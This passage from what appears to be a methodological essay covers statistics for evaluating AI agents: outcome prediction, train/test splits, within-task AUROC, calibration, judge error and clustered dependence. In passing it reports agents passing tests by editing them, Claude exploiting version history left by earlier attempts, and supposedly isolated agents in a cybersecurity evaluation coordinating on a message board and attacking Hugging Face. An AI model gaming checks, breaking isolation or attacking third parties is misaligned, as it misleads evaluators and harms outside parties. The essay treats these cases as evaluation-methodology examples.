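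This is consistent with the poor coverage in the simulation. The lists are meant to contain the observable outcome of a drive, while the simulation's intervals were meant to contain the underlying probability. A list can contain the actual outcome 95 percent of the time even if the probabilities used to build it are off by several percentage points.

### Modelling one step at a time

Another remedy is to estimate how likely each state is to lead to each possible next state, instead of predicting the final outcome directly. The analyst then combines these estimates into a probability of success, by calculation or by simulating many runs. Football analysts call this a state-space model. Each step has its own outcome, the next state, so Brill, Yurko and Wyner put the effective sample size in football at the full number of plays.

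*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) illustrates the benefit with an online shop that shows each visitor one of 100 versions of a page. Suppose each version has 1,000 visitors, of whom 10 percent click through to the checkout, and 5 percent of those who click buy something. The true purchase rate is then 0.5 percent.

If we estimate each version's overall purchase rate separately, we expect only five purchases per version and a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. We can reduce the standard error to 0.05 points by multiplying each version's click rate by the purchase rate at the checkout, which we estimate from the 10,000 clicks on all versions.

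The gain relies on the assumption that visitors at the checkout are equally likely to buy, whichever version they saw. The corresponding assumption for agents is that the current state captures everything in the run's history that affects its outcome. Suppose the state is "all visible tests pass", and half of the runs reach it by fixing the program and half by editing the tests. If 90 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second eventually succeed, the model predicts 50 percent for both. More data would narrow the uncertainty around that estimate without correcting the error for either group.

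The analyst can put more of the history into the state, but then fewer runs share a state. If the state is the entire transcript, no runs share one, so the analyst cannot pool data across runs.

### Temporal-difference training

*Temporal-difference training* pools information between runs without a separate model of the transitions. It uses the fact that correct probabilities have no predictable drift. Instead of comparing every prediction with the final outcome, it compares each prediction with the one at the next step, and only the last prediction with the outcome. With fₜ as the prediction at step t and y as the outcome, it minimises

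(f₁ − f₂)² + (f₂ − f₃)² + … + (f_T − y)².

In each comparison between steps, training holds the later prediction fixed and adjusts only the earlier one, so information about the outcome travels backwards through the run. If many runs pass through similar states, a prediction in the middle of one run reflects the outcomes of all of them, which improves the earlier predictions.

Cheikhi and Russo prove that when a model stores a separate prediction for each state, the gain over direct training on final results depends on how much runs from different starting states share later states. In their simulation of a process with five possible states at each of about 120 steps, the mean squared error for a starting state was about five times smaller than with direct training. For the difference between two starting states, it was up to 100 times smaller, because errors in the predictions for shared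 later states cancel. The two methods gave identical estimates when runs from different starting states met only at the very end.

When the model stores a separate prediction for each state in a table, this training gives the same answer as a state-space model built from the same transitions, so it has the same bias when the state leaves out something important. A neural network can also treat similar transcripts as similar states, even if none repeats exactly. How much this helps has to be tested in experiments.

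Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, tried it on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They trained predictors of whether the robot would complete its task. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, at several points during each attempt. The table shows the scores on tasks left out of training, for a predictor that used the robot model's internal features:

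| Robot model and test | Trained on final outcomes | Temporal-difference training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO simulation | 0.255 | 0.218 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX robot | 0.213 | 0.153 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO simulation | 0.162 | 0.100 |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO simulation | 0.148 | 0.163 |
| π₀-FAST, Franka robot | 0.288 | 0.215 |
| π₀, LIBERO simulation | 0.172 | 0.097 |

Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50 percent scores 0.25. Temporal-difference training improved the score in five of the six cases, in some by a lot. With a simpler network that looked at one step at a time, it also improved the score in five of six cases, but the changes were small, from 0.005 worse to 0.027 better.

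Some of the improvement from temporal-difference training may come from the measure of error it used. It minimised squared differences, which are closer to the Brier score used in the test, while the predictors trained on final outcomes minimised cross-entropy.

Researchers who train language models disagree about the method. *Le Critique* (2026) trains its predictor on the final reward at every point in the text and advises against temporal-difference targets because they introduce bias. If the prediction at step 30 is wrong, training on these targets copies the error to step 29, then to earlier steps. Avoiding this bias matters a great deal in that paper, which uses the predictions to calculate unbiased updates to the language model. Someone who only wants accurate probabilities may accept a small bias in return for much less noise.

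Liu and colleagues found a related problem when they used changes in predicted success to reward an agent's individual actions. The agent scored 39.8 percent on a tool-use benchmark when the reward used only the change from one step to the next, 46.3 percent without any such reward, and 51.8 percent when the reward combined changes over many steps. These results are a reason not to read much into the change between two successive predictions. They don't show which training method gives better probabilities, because Liu and colleagues trained the predictor on final outcomes in every version.

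## Testing an outcome-probability model on new tasks

Analysts usually test an outcome-probability model by fitting it to part of a log and checking its predictions on the rest. The test is informative only if the held-back part differs from the training data as much as the runs the model will be used on. Splitting the rows at random breaks this condition because it may put steps 11 and 13 of a run in the training data and step 12 in the test data, and all three have the same label. The model can then predict the outcome correctly from a detail that identifies the run, such as an unusual file name, without having learned how runs succeed.

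Splitting by run keeps the steps of a run together, but runs on the same prompt may still be in both the training and test data. The model can then learn which prompts agents usually fail on. Splitting by task (a prompt and the environment the agent works in) prevents this.

| Split | What the model has already seen | Use that the test imitates |
|---|---|---|
| By row | Other steps of the same run, with its outcome | None, because a live run has no known outcome to look up |
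| By run | Other runs on the same task | New runs on tasks already in the log, such as a fixed prompt set |
| By task | Only other tasks | Runs on tasks that are not in the log |

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, measured how the split between training and test data changes a model's error rate. The model had to recognise what each of 30 people was doing from phone-sensor data. When they split the 10,299 records at random, the error rate was about 2 percent. When they split the records by person, it was 27 percent with data from two people and 7 to 9 percent with data from all 30.

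They explain the gap with an imaginary test for Parkinson's disease based on walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. A model that has seen earlier records of all four classifies every new record from them correctly, because it has learned that whoever walks at 0.4 is healthy. For people it has not seen, its accuracy is roughly 50 percent.

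Some uses need a stricter split than a split by task. If a model will monitor agents in new code repositories, the test should hold out whole repositories, just as Saeb and colleagues would hold out whole clinical sites.

### New agents on old tasks

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) use outcome prediction in *EarlyEval* to make benchmarks cheaper to run. Their system monitors an agent's run, stops it once the outcome seems clear, and records the predicted outcome as the score. They trained it on more than 21,000 runs from three benchmarks, using features such as counts of edits and errors, the text of actions and, where available, overlap with a reference solution.

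On SWE-bench Verified, the system saved 26 percent of steps. Its predictions for the runs it stopped were 95 percent accurate, and agents' success rates changed by 1.1 percentage points on average. On the other two benchmarks, it saved 13 to 25 percent of steps at 89 to 97 percent accuracy.

Shi and colleagues split the data by task only to set some aside for calibrating the probabilities. For the reported results, they left out one agent at a time, so the training data included other agents' runs on the test tasks. This suits their purpose of repeatedly evaluating new agents on an established benchmark, but it doesn't show how well the system would predict outcomes on new tasks.

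Even in its intended use, early stopping may lower the best agents' scores more than those of other agents. In a TerminalBench test on agents whose language model was absent from the training data, it lowered success rates by 2.0 points on average, but by 3.6, 1.2 and 4.6 points for the top three agents. In this comparison, the system could only stop runs as failures, and better agents have more successes to lose. The system may also predict failure when a better agent attempts a task that every earlier agent failed. Shi and colleagues recommend using complete runs for final scores.

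### A predictor that never looks at the run

Studies of failure prediction mostly report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen run with the event gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen run without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose a predictor gives every run in the invented dataset the event rate of its prompt, such as 0.3 for all ten runs on the prompt with three events. The 22 runs with an event and the 78 without one form 22 × 78 = 1,716 pairs. The predictor ranks 1,525 of them correctly, ties on 106 and gets 85 wrong:

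pooled AUROC = (1,525 + 106/2) / 1,716 = 0.92.

This looks like an excellent monitor, but it can't tell any two runs on the same prompt apart. The 88 pairs that share a prompt are all ties, so its AUROC within prompts is exactly 0.5. Pooling hides this because

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within prompts) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between prompts),

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same prompt, here 88/1,716 or 5.1 percent. A predictor that also ranked runs perfectly within each prompt would only raise the pooled score from 0.92 to about 0.95.

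When every prompt has the same number of runs, w is the within-prompt share of the observed variance, divided by the number of prompts, so it shrinks as a benchmark gains prompts. With one run per prompt, w is zero. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports a w of about 0.07 percent in a log of 500 tasks with ten runs each.

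The prompt rates in this example include each run's own outcome, which inflates the predictor's AUROC. Calculating each run's rate from only the other nine runs on its prompt lowers the pooled AUROC to 0.85, but it ranks runs within a prompt in the wrong order. On the prompt with three events, a run with an event gets 2/9 and a run without one gets 3/9, so every pair of one with and one without is misordered. To avoid this, a within-prompt test should give this kind of predictor the same score for all runs on a prompt.

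A model can often judge how hard a new task is from its description, so a task split doesn't remove the influence of difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that reached an AUROC of 0.841 on unseen SWE-bench tasks using only properties of the tasks. Testing whether a model can predict which run will fail therefore requires both a task split and a comparison of runs within each task. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) likewise argue that the ranking of patients within a hospital matters most if the model will guide decisions there.

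### How much early signal remains within tasks

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied this comparison to several large logs, always holding both the task and the language model fixed. One log has 80,036 runs of a coding agent with three of Meta's Llama 3 models. They split it by task and predicted failure from the first few steps:

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within task and model |
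|---|---|---|
| First 2 steps | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 steps | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 steps | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 steps | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only the failure rate for that task and model | 0.95 | 0.50 |

In a second log, with 67,074 runs by the stronger Qwen3-Coder model, the AUROC within tasks stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 for the first 20 steps, while the pooled AUROC was about 0.67. On held-out tasks from this log, the EarlyEval system reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, when the AUROC within tasks is necessarily 0.5. After five steps, its AUROC within tasks was still only 0.45 to 0.52.

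Failures seem easier to foresee in weaker agents. In a log with 17 language models, the AUROC within tasks was 0.83 for the weakest model but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that strength is the cause.

When the model makes its prediction can also inflate its score. One published method predicts the outcome after 25 percent of a run, but nobody knows when a live run is 25 percent complete. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the method and got an AUROC of 0.63 at that point, compared with 0.57 at a fixed step number, where the model had seen a similar amount of the run. The 25 percent mark partly reveals the run's final length, which alone gave an AUROC of 0.61.

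*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found a similar pattern in language models solving mathematics problems. A reconstruction of a published method that uses a model's internal state after four tokens had an AUROC of 0.85 across runs pooled from all problems, but 0.50, or chance level, among runs on the same problem.

Measuring AUROC within tasks requires tasks with both outcomes, and therefore repeated runs. A task with an event rate of 10 percent shows both outcomes in 27 percent of batches of three runs and 65 percent of batches of ten. If a predictor knows nothing about individual runs, its AUROC within tasks varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

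√(Σ ab(a+b+1)/12) / Σ ab,

where a and b are the numbers of runs with and without the event on each task. For the invented data this is 0.10, so even a score of 0.65 would be consistent with chance. With 142 mixed tasks in one of their tests, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had a standard error of 0.019. That was enough to rule out scores above about 0.55 but not a weak signal of 0.53.

### Separating foresight from depth

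Predictions made at each step can also succeed easily for another reason. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent to state at each step how confident it was that the run would succeed, rewarding it when its confidence was close to the actual outcome. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation.

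Before training, 20.1 percent of runs succeeded, but only 5.7 percent of steps belonged to successful runs, which means that failed runs were about four times as long. A low step number is therefore a sign of success, and a predictor that knows only the step number can do well. Hathidara compared steps in several ways to separate this effect from task difficulty and from real foresight about a run:

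| Steps compared | AUROC before training | AUROC after training, four reward designs |
|---|---|---|
| All steps, pooled | 0.74 | 0.74–0.80 |
| First three steps, pooled | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| First three steps, using each task's average confidence | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| First three steps, within the same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Same task and same step number | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 |

Before training, step number alone scored 0.82 over all steps, better than the agent's own confidence, but 0.50 in the first three steps. Training made the agent better at recognising early which tasks it would fail. It didn't measurably improve the agent's ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one, but only 15 to 20 of the 128 test tasks had mixed outcomes, so the test could have missed a moderate improvement.

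In a second environment, TextWorld, the AUROC within tasks rose by 0.07 in the first three steps, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.13. But a control agent that Hathidara rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format scored 0.517, while the agent with the full training scored 0.506. The improvement is therefore poor evidence that rewarding accurate confidence taught the agent foresight.

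### When some runs on the new task are already labelled

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) report the most encouraging within-task results in *Divergent Paths*. They kept only tasks with mixed outcomes, ran each of three models 50 times per task, and converted every action and response into an embedding. They then fitted simple classifiers separately to each task, using about 33 labelled runs, and predicted the outcomes of the remaining runs. The best classifier for each combination of benchmark and model had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.95.

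They then trained a network called Precog-RM to place successful and failed runs of the same task far apart, and tested it on the third of the tasks they had held out. For each new task, the network needs a few labelled runs, typically four successes and four failures, and compares further runs with them. This test represents a case between the run split and the task split, where the task is new but someone has already scored some runs on it.

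The high scores are for complete runs, in which the decisive mistake or success has usually already happened, so they are consistent with the weak early signals. When Precog-RM was allowed to stop runs early once its confidence reached 90 percent, it stopped 45 percent of runs on the customer-service benchmark Tau2-Bench with 84 percent accuracy, and 37 percent on the function-calling benchmark BFCLv3 with 90 percent accuracy. On a medical benchmark, its early predictions were close to chance. On benchmarks it wasn't trained on, it did no better than an untrained network.

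### What a pooled score is good for

A high pooled score is useful for deciding which tasks to attempt, give to a stronger model or send to a person. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated choosing which tasks to attempt by replaying recorded runs under a budget of 2 million tokens. Working through 500 tasks in turn solved 53. Favouring tasks with a high estimated chance of success per token solved 162, close to the 173 solved with perfect knowledge of success rates. The estimates came partly from another model's results on the same tasks. The replay also used each task's average token use from the complete log, which a real user would have to estimate.

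Stopping unpromising runs after five steps was much less useful than choosing tasks well. In a comparison on 250 tasks, it led to 17 to 49 fewer solved tasks, depending on the budget. Adding a monitor for unpromising runs to good task selection would have helped only if the monitor's AUROC within tasks had reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

Hathidara's untrained agent was also good at this kind of triage. If it had attempted only the half of tasks with the highest early confidence, its success rate would have been 36 percent (with a 95 percent interval of 25 to 50 percent from resampling tasks) instead of 20 percent. A team that checks transcripts for violations could likewise start with the prompts that have the highest predicted risk.

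### Uncertainty on a calibration curve

AUROC depends only on the order of predictions, so halving every probability leaves it unchanged. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that decisions such as handing a task to a person depend on the probabilities themselves. A calibration curve checks the probabilities by grouping predictions into bins and comparing each bin's average prediction with the share of steps in that bin that belong to successful runs.

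Suppose the bin for 70 to 80 percent contains 400 steps from ten runs of 40 steps each, and six of the runs succeeded. The observed success rate is 60 percent, with a standard error of 15 points even if the runs are independent, so a true rate of 75 percent is plausible. Applying the binomial formula to the 400 steps would give a standard error of only 2.4 points and make the model look clearly overconfident. A calibration curve should therefore show the number of runs and tasks in each bin as well as the number of steps.

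The cluster bootstrap gives suitable intervals if the analyst resamples whole tasks and recalculates the Brier score and the whole curve for each resample, keeping the same bins. This matters because one run can affect many bins. A run whose predicted chance climbs from 30 to 90 percent before it succeeds raises the observed rate in every bin it passes through, so several neighbouring bins above the diagonal may come from one lucky task. To compare two models, an analyst should use the same resampled tasks for both.

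Hathidara resampled tasks for the live agents but individual steps for the models tested on recorded runs, and acknowledges that resampling steps understates the uncertainty. For one shopping environment, the reported AUROC is 0.85, with an interval of 0.77 to 0.91, but only about 20 of the steps came from successful runs. If those steps came from a handful of runs, an interval that accounted for this would be much wider.

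These intervals describe average calibration over similar tasks. A model can be right on average and wrong on every task, for instance by predicting 50 percent on two tasks with success rates of 10 and 90 percent. In *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling*, Barreñada, Campo and colleagues (2025) address this problem in medicine by adding a wider prediction interval, which shows where a new hospital's calibration curve might lie. They note that there is no commonly accepted way to draw calibration curves for clustered data.

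Calibration can also fail when the agent changes. Shi and colleagues tested EarlyEval on TerminalBench agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. Of the runs it stopped and labeled as successes at a threshold of 85 percent, only 69 percent succeeded.

A Brier score needs a baseline for comparison as well as an interval. Hathidara's training lowered the score over all steps from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Always predicting the average success rate per step (4.6 to 5.7 percent, depending on the experiment) would also have scored 0.044 to 0.054. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning that success is rare, as Hathidara acknowledges. In the first three steps, the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157, slightly better than the 0.151 to 0.162 for a constant prediction.

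### Weighting by run or by step

If a monitor will act on its prediction at every step, the test should weight all steps equally. Longer runs then count for more, as they will when the monitor is in use. If someone will decide only once per run, say at step 10, the test should use only the step 10 prediction from each run that gets that far.

When testing live predictions, dividing each prediction's weight by the length of its run, so that every run has the same total weight, is risky for the same reason as in training. In the earlier example, where runs either succeed soon or fail late, the correct prediction is 50 percent but the weighted success rate is 80 percent, so a correct model looks badly calibrated.

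Raghu and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of scores over the steps of a run rewards honest probabilities if the weights are fixed in advance. However, when runs differ in length, they make the weights add up to 1 within each run, so the weights depend on the run's final length, which is unknown during the run. If the weights within each run are equal, a model in the example would get its best expected score by predicting 80 percent. Scoring at fixed step numbers avoids this problem and counts each run once per checkpoint, although later checkpoints describe only the runs that last that long.

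## Dependence that prompts do not explain

Clustering by prompt allows for correlation between runs on the same prompt, but it still treats runs on different prompts as independent. Suppose a search tool failed for an hour while the runs in the invented dataset were being collected, causing one extra event on each of the ten prompts. The event rate would rise by 10 percentage points, but the standard error would stay at 0.096 because it is calculated from the differences between prompts, which wouldn't change.

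To find such shared causes, an analyst needs a record of each run's seed, judge, model version, machine and start time. If runs on different prompts agree more often when they share one of these, the analyst has to account for that dependence when computing the standard error.

### Seeds and starting states

A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied agents that repeatedly answer a question from a store of notes and add each answer to the store. The seed determined which invented company the question was about and which false figure the researchers planted in the notes. Five models ran on every seed, and the researchers measured what share of the notes was false at the end. In one version of the experiment, the variance in this share broke down as follows:

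| Seeds | Runs | Between seeds | Between models | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 2.0% | 94.4% | 3.6% |
| 9 | 45 | 68.8% | 14.2% | 17.0% |

With nine seeds and five models per seed, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.688 = 3.75, so the 45 runs give as much information as 12 independent runs. Adding more models to the same nine seeds would hardly make the average more precise.

The first three seeds did not show this. All five models ended up with mostly false notes on four of the nine seeds and mostly true notes on the other five. Three seeds picked at random from these nine would all come from the same group one time in six. The first three probably did, because on average only about 16 percent of their notes were false. When Chen and colleagues later used 44 new seeds, the design effect was between 3.56 and 3.66.

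Three seeds can also give a misleading event rate. In another version of the experiment, one model's notes ended up mostly false on none of the first three seeds but on 68 percent of the 44 new ones.

The seed mattered so much because it chose the topic, so it functioned almost as a prompt. An analyst who saw the same question template in every run could easily have counted only one prompt across all of them. If a seed only affects which words a model samples, evaluators have less reason to expect runs that share it to end alike. They can avoid the problem by giving every run its own seed, or account for it by treating each seed as a cluster.

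Runs can also share a starting state by accident. Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data or exhausted memory can make several runs fail together. Leftovers can also raise scores, as in some internal tests where Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. An event rate that changes with the order of runs on a machine is one sign of shared state. Starting every run from a clean environment prevents it.

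### Repeated ratings and biased judges

Evaluators often use a language model to judge whether each run contains the event. Asking the model about the same run ten times provides much less information than ten independent judgments would.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven language models. The models judged whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer, and each rated every item ten times under each of three prompts. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten ratings therefore carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of ratings would carry no more information than two independent ones (1/0.50).

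Rating each of 100 runs ten times produces 1,000 ratings, but they still cover only 100 runs. Rating more runs once each is usually a better use of the same budget.

A judge can also be wrong in the same direction on many different runs. Let p be the true event rate, f the share of event-free runs in which the judge wrongly reports an event, and g the share of events that the judge misses. Then

reported rate = p(1−g) + (1−p)f.

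If p is 1 percent, f is 5 percent and g is 10 percent, the judge reports an event in 5.85 percent of runs. A million runs would give a very small standard error, but the estimated rate would still be almost six times too high because more data doesn't reduce this bias. Correlated ratings are a separate problem that makes an estimate less precise than it looks.

Solving the equation for p gives a correction:

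p = (reported rate − f) / (1 − f − g).

The evaluator can estimate f and g by having people check some of the runs, but a small sample may not give precise enough estimates. If people check 200 event-free runs and find that the judge flagged ten of them, the estimate of f has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. This alone adds an error of about 1.8 points to the corrected rate, which is more than the true rate of 1 percent.

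Some statistical methods estimate a judge's errors from repeated ratings alone, without human labels. The standard version assumes that ratings of the same item are independent given the right answer. Zhang and Martinez tested this version in 42 settings, and its 95 percent interval for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the value calculated from human labels. A beta-binomial version that allows for correlation reached 90 percent coverage on the balanced half of the benchmark. This version generally needs at least five ratings per item and assumes that the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

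### Batches, machines and dates

A batch is a set of runs that an evaluator launches together, usually with the same model version and on the same machines. Anything about the batch that raises or lowers the event rate does so for every prompt at once.

*Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* measured one such effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out in a command line. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources, which is often more than the gap between the top agents on a leaderboard. To address this in version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers ran the tasks with plenty of spare time, processing power and memory, then chose limits that don't affect the final scores.

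Batch effects matter most when the estimate is otherwise precise, as in repeated testing on a fixed set of prompts. Suppose batches shift the event rate with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. For a claim about new prompts, this raises the standard error from the invented dataset only from 0.096 to 0.098. But a thousand runs on each of the ten prompts would give a standard error of 0.003 for those ten prompts alone, and the batch effect would raise that to 0.020.

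A hosted model can also change without notice. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) compared a fully English version of an agent benchmark with versions that had some components in another language. Some of the runs were at least a day apart, and the provider offered no fixed model version. The paper therefore calls a difference of 1.11 points between two benchmark versions particularly uncertain. It suggests repeating the comparison within one period and in reverse order.

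*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) had a similar problem. It tested different setups of coding agents on consecutive days, so changes at the provider could have caused part of the measured gain. A comparison within a single day showed a difference in the same direction, which makes that explanation less likely.

An apparent change over time may also come from the people who score the runs. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), reviewers scored recordings of an agent's interviews in batches about two weeks apart. The batch explained 1.4 percent of the variance in scores, and the batch and the reviewer together explained 16.2 percent. If a strict reviewer had scored one batch and a lenient reviewer the next, the agent would have seemed to improve. The paper recommends having at least one reviewer score part of every batch and giving some recordings in each batch to two reviewers.

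If we take the 1.4 percent as ρ, 500 recordings from one batch estimate the agent's long-run average only about as precisely as 63 independent ones would.

Spreading runs over several batches reduces the effect of any one batch. Evaluators can also include the same few prompts in every batch and compare the results across batches to detect changes in the model or the machines.

### Agents in contact with each other

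Runs can also affect each other directly. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

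Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives 58 percent, with a binomial standard error of 1.4 points. That standard error is correct only if the agents decided independently, but they were reading each other's messages and giving each other tasks. In a random sample of 30 runs, METR found that nine had received tasks that originated with the same coordinating agent.

Even 700 linked decisions can tell us little about the probability of an attack. As a hypothetical example, if the whole evaluation were repeated many times, an attack might start in one repeat out of 20 and 700 of the 1,200 agents might join it, while in the other 19 repeats nobody attacks. The average attack rate would be 2.9 percent, but the rate in any single repeat would be either 0 or 58 percent. The standard deviation between repeats would be 12.7 points and the correlation between agents in the same repeat (ρ) would be 0.57, so the 1,200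 agents would provide only as much information about the average rate as 1.8 independent ones.

For estimating the probability that an evaluation like this one leads to an attack, the incident is therefore one event in one trial. An exact 95 percent interval for that probability runs from 2.5 to 100 percent. Even this interval may be misleading, because the evaluation drew attention only after an attack. A fair estimate must also count similar evaluations that passed without incident.

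For some events, the number of observations may be slightly higher than one. Agents had set up a different message board about five hours before the main one, so agents establishing contact may count as two partly separate observations. But many agents also shared a launch time, and large parts of two launch batches stopped at the same moment for reasons METR could not determine.

Clustering by prompt can't correct for this dependence, because agents with different prompts worked together. The analyst has to put all agents that could reach each other into one cluster, including those that didn't join the attack. To get more observations, evaluators need separate groups with no channel between them. Twenty such groups provide twenty observations of whether an attack develops, however many agents each group contains. The probability that an agent attacks when it is alone is a different quantity,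 and to estimate it, evaluators need runs that someone has checked were isolated.

### Agents crossed with prompts

Most evaluations have several shared causes at once. In a crossed design, every agent attempts every prompt, so each run belongs to two clusters. With A agents, K prompts and m runs of each combination, the variance of the pooled rate for similar agents on similar prompts is

Var(rate) = (variance between agents)/A + (variance between prompts)/K + (interaction variance)/(AK) + (variance within combinations)/(AKm).

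The interaction variance measures how much agents differ in which prompts cause them trouble. Here is a small invented example, separate from the main dataset, with four agents, four prompts and ten runs of each combination:

| Events in 10 runs | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Agent B | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Agent C | 3 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 20 |
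| Agent D | 3 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 29 |
| Total | 6 | 13 | 19 | 26 | 64 |

The pooled rate is 64/160 = 0.40, so we would expect 16 events for each agent and for each prompt. As in the ordinary clustered standard error, we sum the squared differences between each cluster's observed and expected event counts. The agents' counts differ from 16 by −11, −6, 4 and 13, which gives 342. The prompts' counts differ by −10, −3, 3 and 10, which gives 218.

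Adding these two sums would count some pairs of runs twice, because runs that share both an agent and a prompt appear in both. Two-way clustering therefore subtracts the corresponding sum for the 16 combinations, which is 166:

SE² = (342 + 218 − 166) / 160² = 0.0154.

| Correlation allowed for | Standard error |
|---|---|
| None (binomial) | 0.039 |
| Within prompts | 0.092 |
| Within agents | 0.116 |
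| Within prompts and within agents | 0.124 |

The last figure is too small, because clustered standard errors need more than four clusters in each direction. We can instead estimate the four variances separately, as in the analysis of variance for a single agent. They are about 0.064 between agents, 0.038 between prompts, 0.014 for the interaction between agent and prompt, and 0.151 between runs of the same agent on the same prompt. The formula then gives a standard error of 0.165. With many agents and many prompts, the two methods would give nearly the same result.

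An evaluator can also use the formula to decide which runs to add. Unlimited repeats of these 16 combinations would lower the standard error only from 0.165 to 0.163. Unlimited prompts would lower it to 0.127, and lowering it further would require more agents. If the claim is only about these four agents, the term for agents drops out and the standard error is 0.107.

### One batch, one seed or one agent

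Suppose all 160 runs came from a single batch that raised every event probability by 5 percentage points. We could not detect this shift from the data, because it is the same for every run. With D batches, the variance formula would have another term, the variance between batches divided by D. If we leave this term out, we are assuming that it is zero.

If all the runs share one batch, seed or judge, the term for that factor cannot be estimated, just as the agent term cannot be from a log with one agent. In either case, the analyst can limit the claim to the conditions tested or show the interval for several assumed values of the unknown term.

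Even with several agents and batches, we can separate their effects only if different agents run in the same batches. If agent A ran only on Monday and agent B only on Tuesday, the difference between their results could come from the agents or from the day. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes the same point about leaderboards that combine several benchmarks. If every model appeared on only one benchmark, nobody could separate a model's general ability from its performance on that benchmark. The paper can separate them because nine models appear on all nine of its benchmarks.

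### Comparing two agents on the same prompts

Shared causes can also make an estimate of the difference between two agents more precise, because anything that affects both equally cancels when we subtract one result from the other. This happens in Wang's comparisons of models on the same questions.

Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the two agents' event rates across prompts, and let r be the correlation between those rates. If both agents attempt the same k prompts, then

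Var(difference) = (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) / k.

With different prompts for each agent, the last term would be zero. Suppose a second agent attempts the ten prompts of the main dataset:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 22 |
| Second agent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
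| Difference | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

The event rates differ by 7 points. The correlation between the two agents' rates is 0.92. The standard error of the difference is 0.042, but it would have been 0.119 if the agents had attempted different sets of ten prompts. Using the same prompts for both agents therefore reduces the standard error as much as using about eight times as many separate prompts would.

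Even so, the 95 percent interval for the difference is −3 to 17 points, so these data don't show which agent has the lower rate. Pairing also doesn't reduce the uncertainty about either agent's own rate, which is still estimated from ten prompts.

The same reasoning applies to seeds. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) simulated an economy of 100 households in which a program learned to set taxes, with and without a universal basic income. Both versions ran on the same 22 seeds. The correlation between them ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the goal and outcome.

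When the program's goal combined economic output and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient for wealth, a standard measure of inequality, by 0.039. The paired 95 percent interval for this change was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as independent widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, too wide to show whether inequality fell.

If both versions vary equally, N paired runs with correlation r estimate the difference between the versions as precisely as N/(1−r) independent runs. At a correlation of 0.9, Sharma's 44 runs would estimate it as precisely as 440 independent runs.

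Shared seeds may help less with language-model agents. In this simulation, a seed fixed the starting conditions, the random events and the learning process, but a seed often controls much less when the model runs on a provider's servers. Chen and colleagues accidentally repeated 45 runs with the same seeds and a temperature of zero, and the results still differed slightly.

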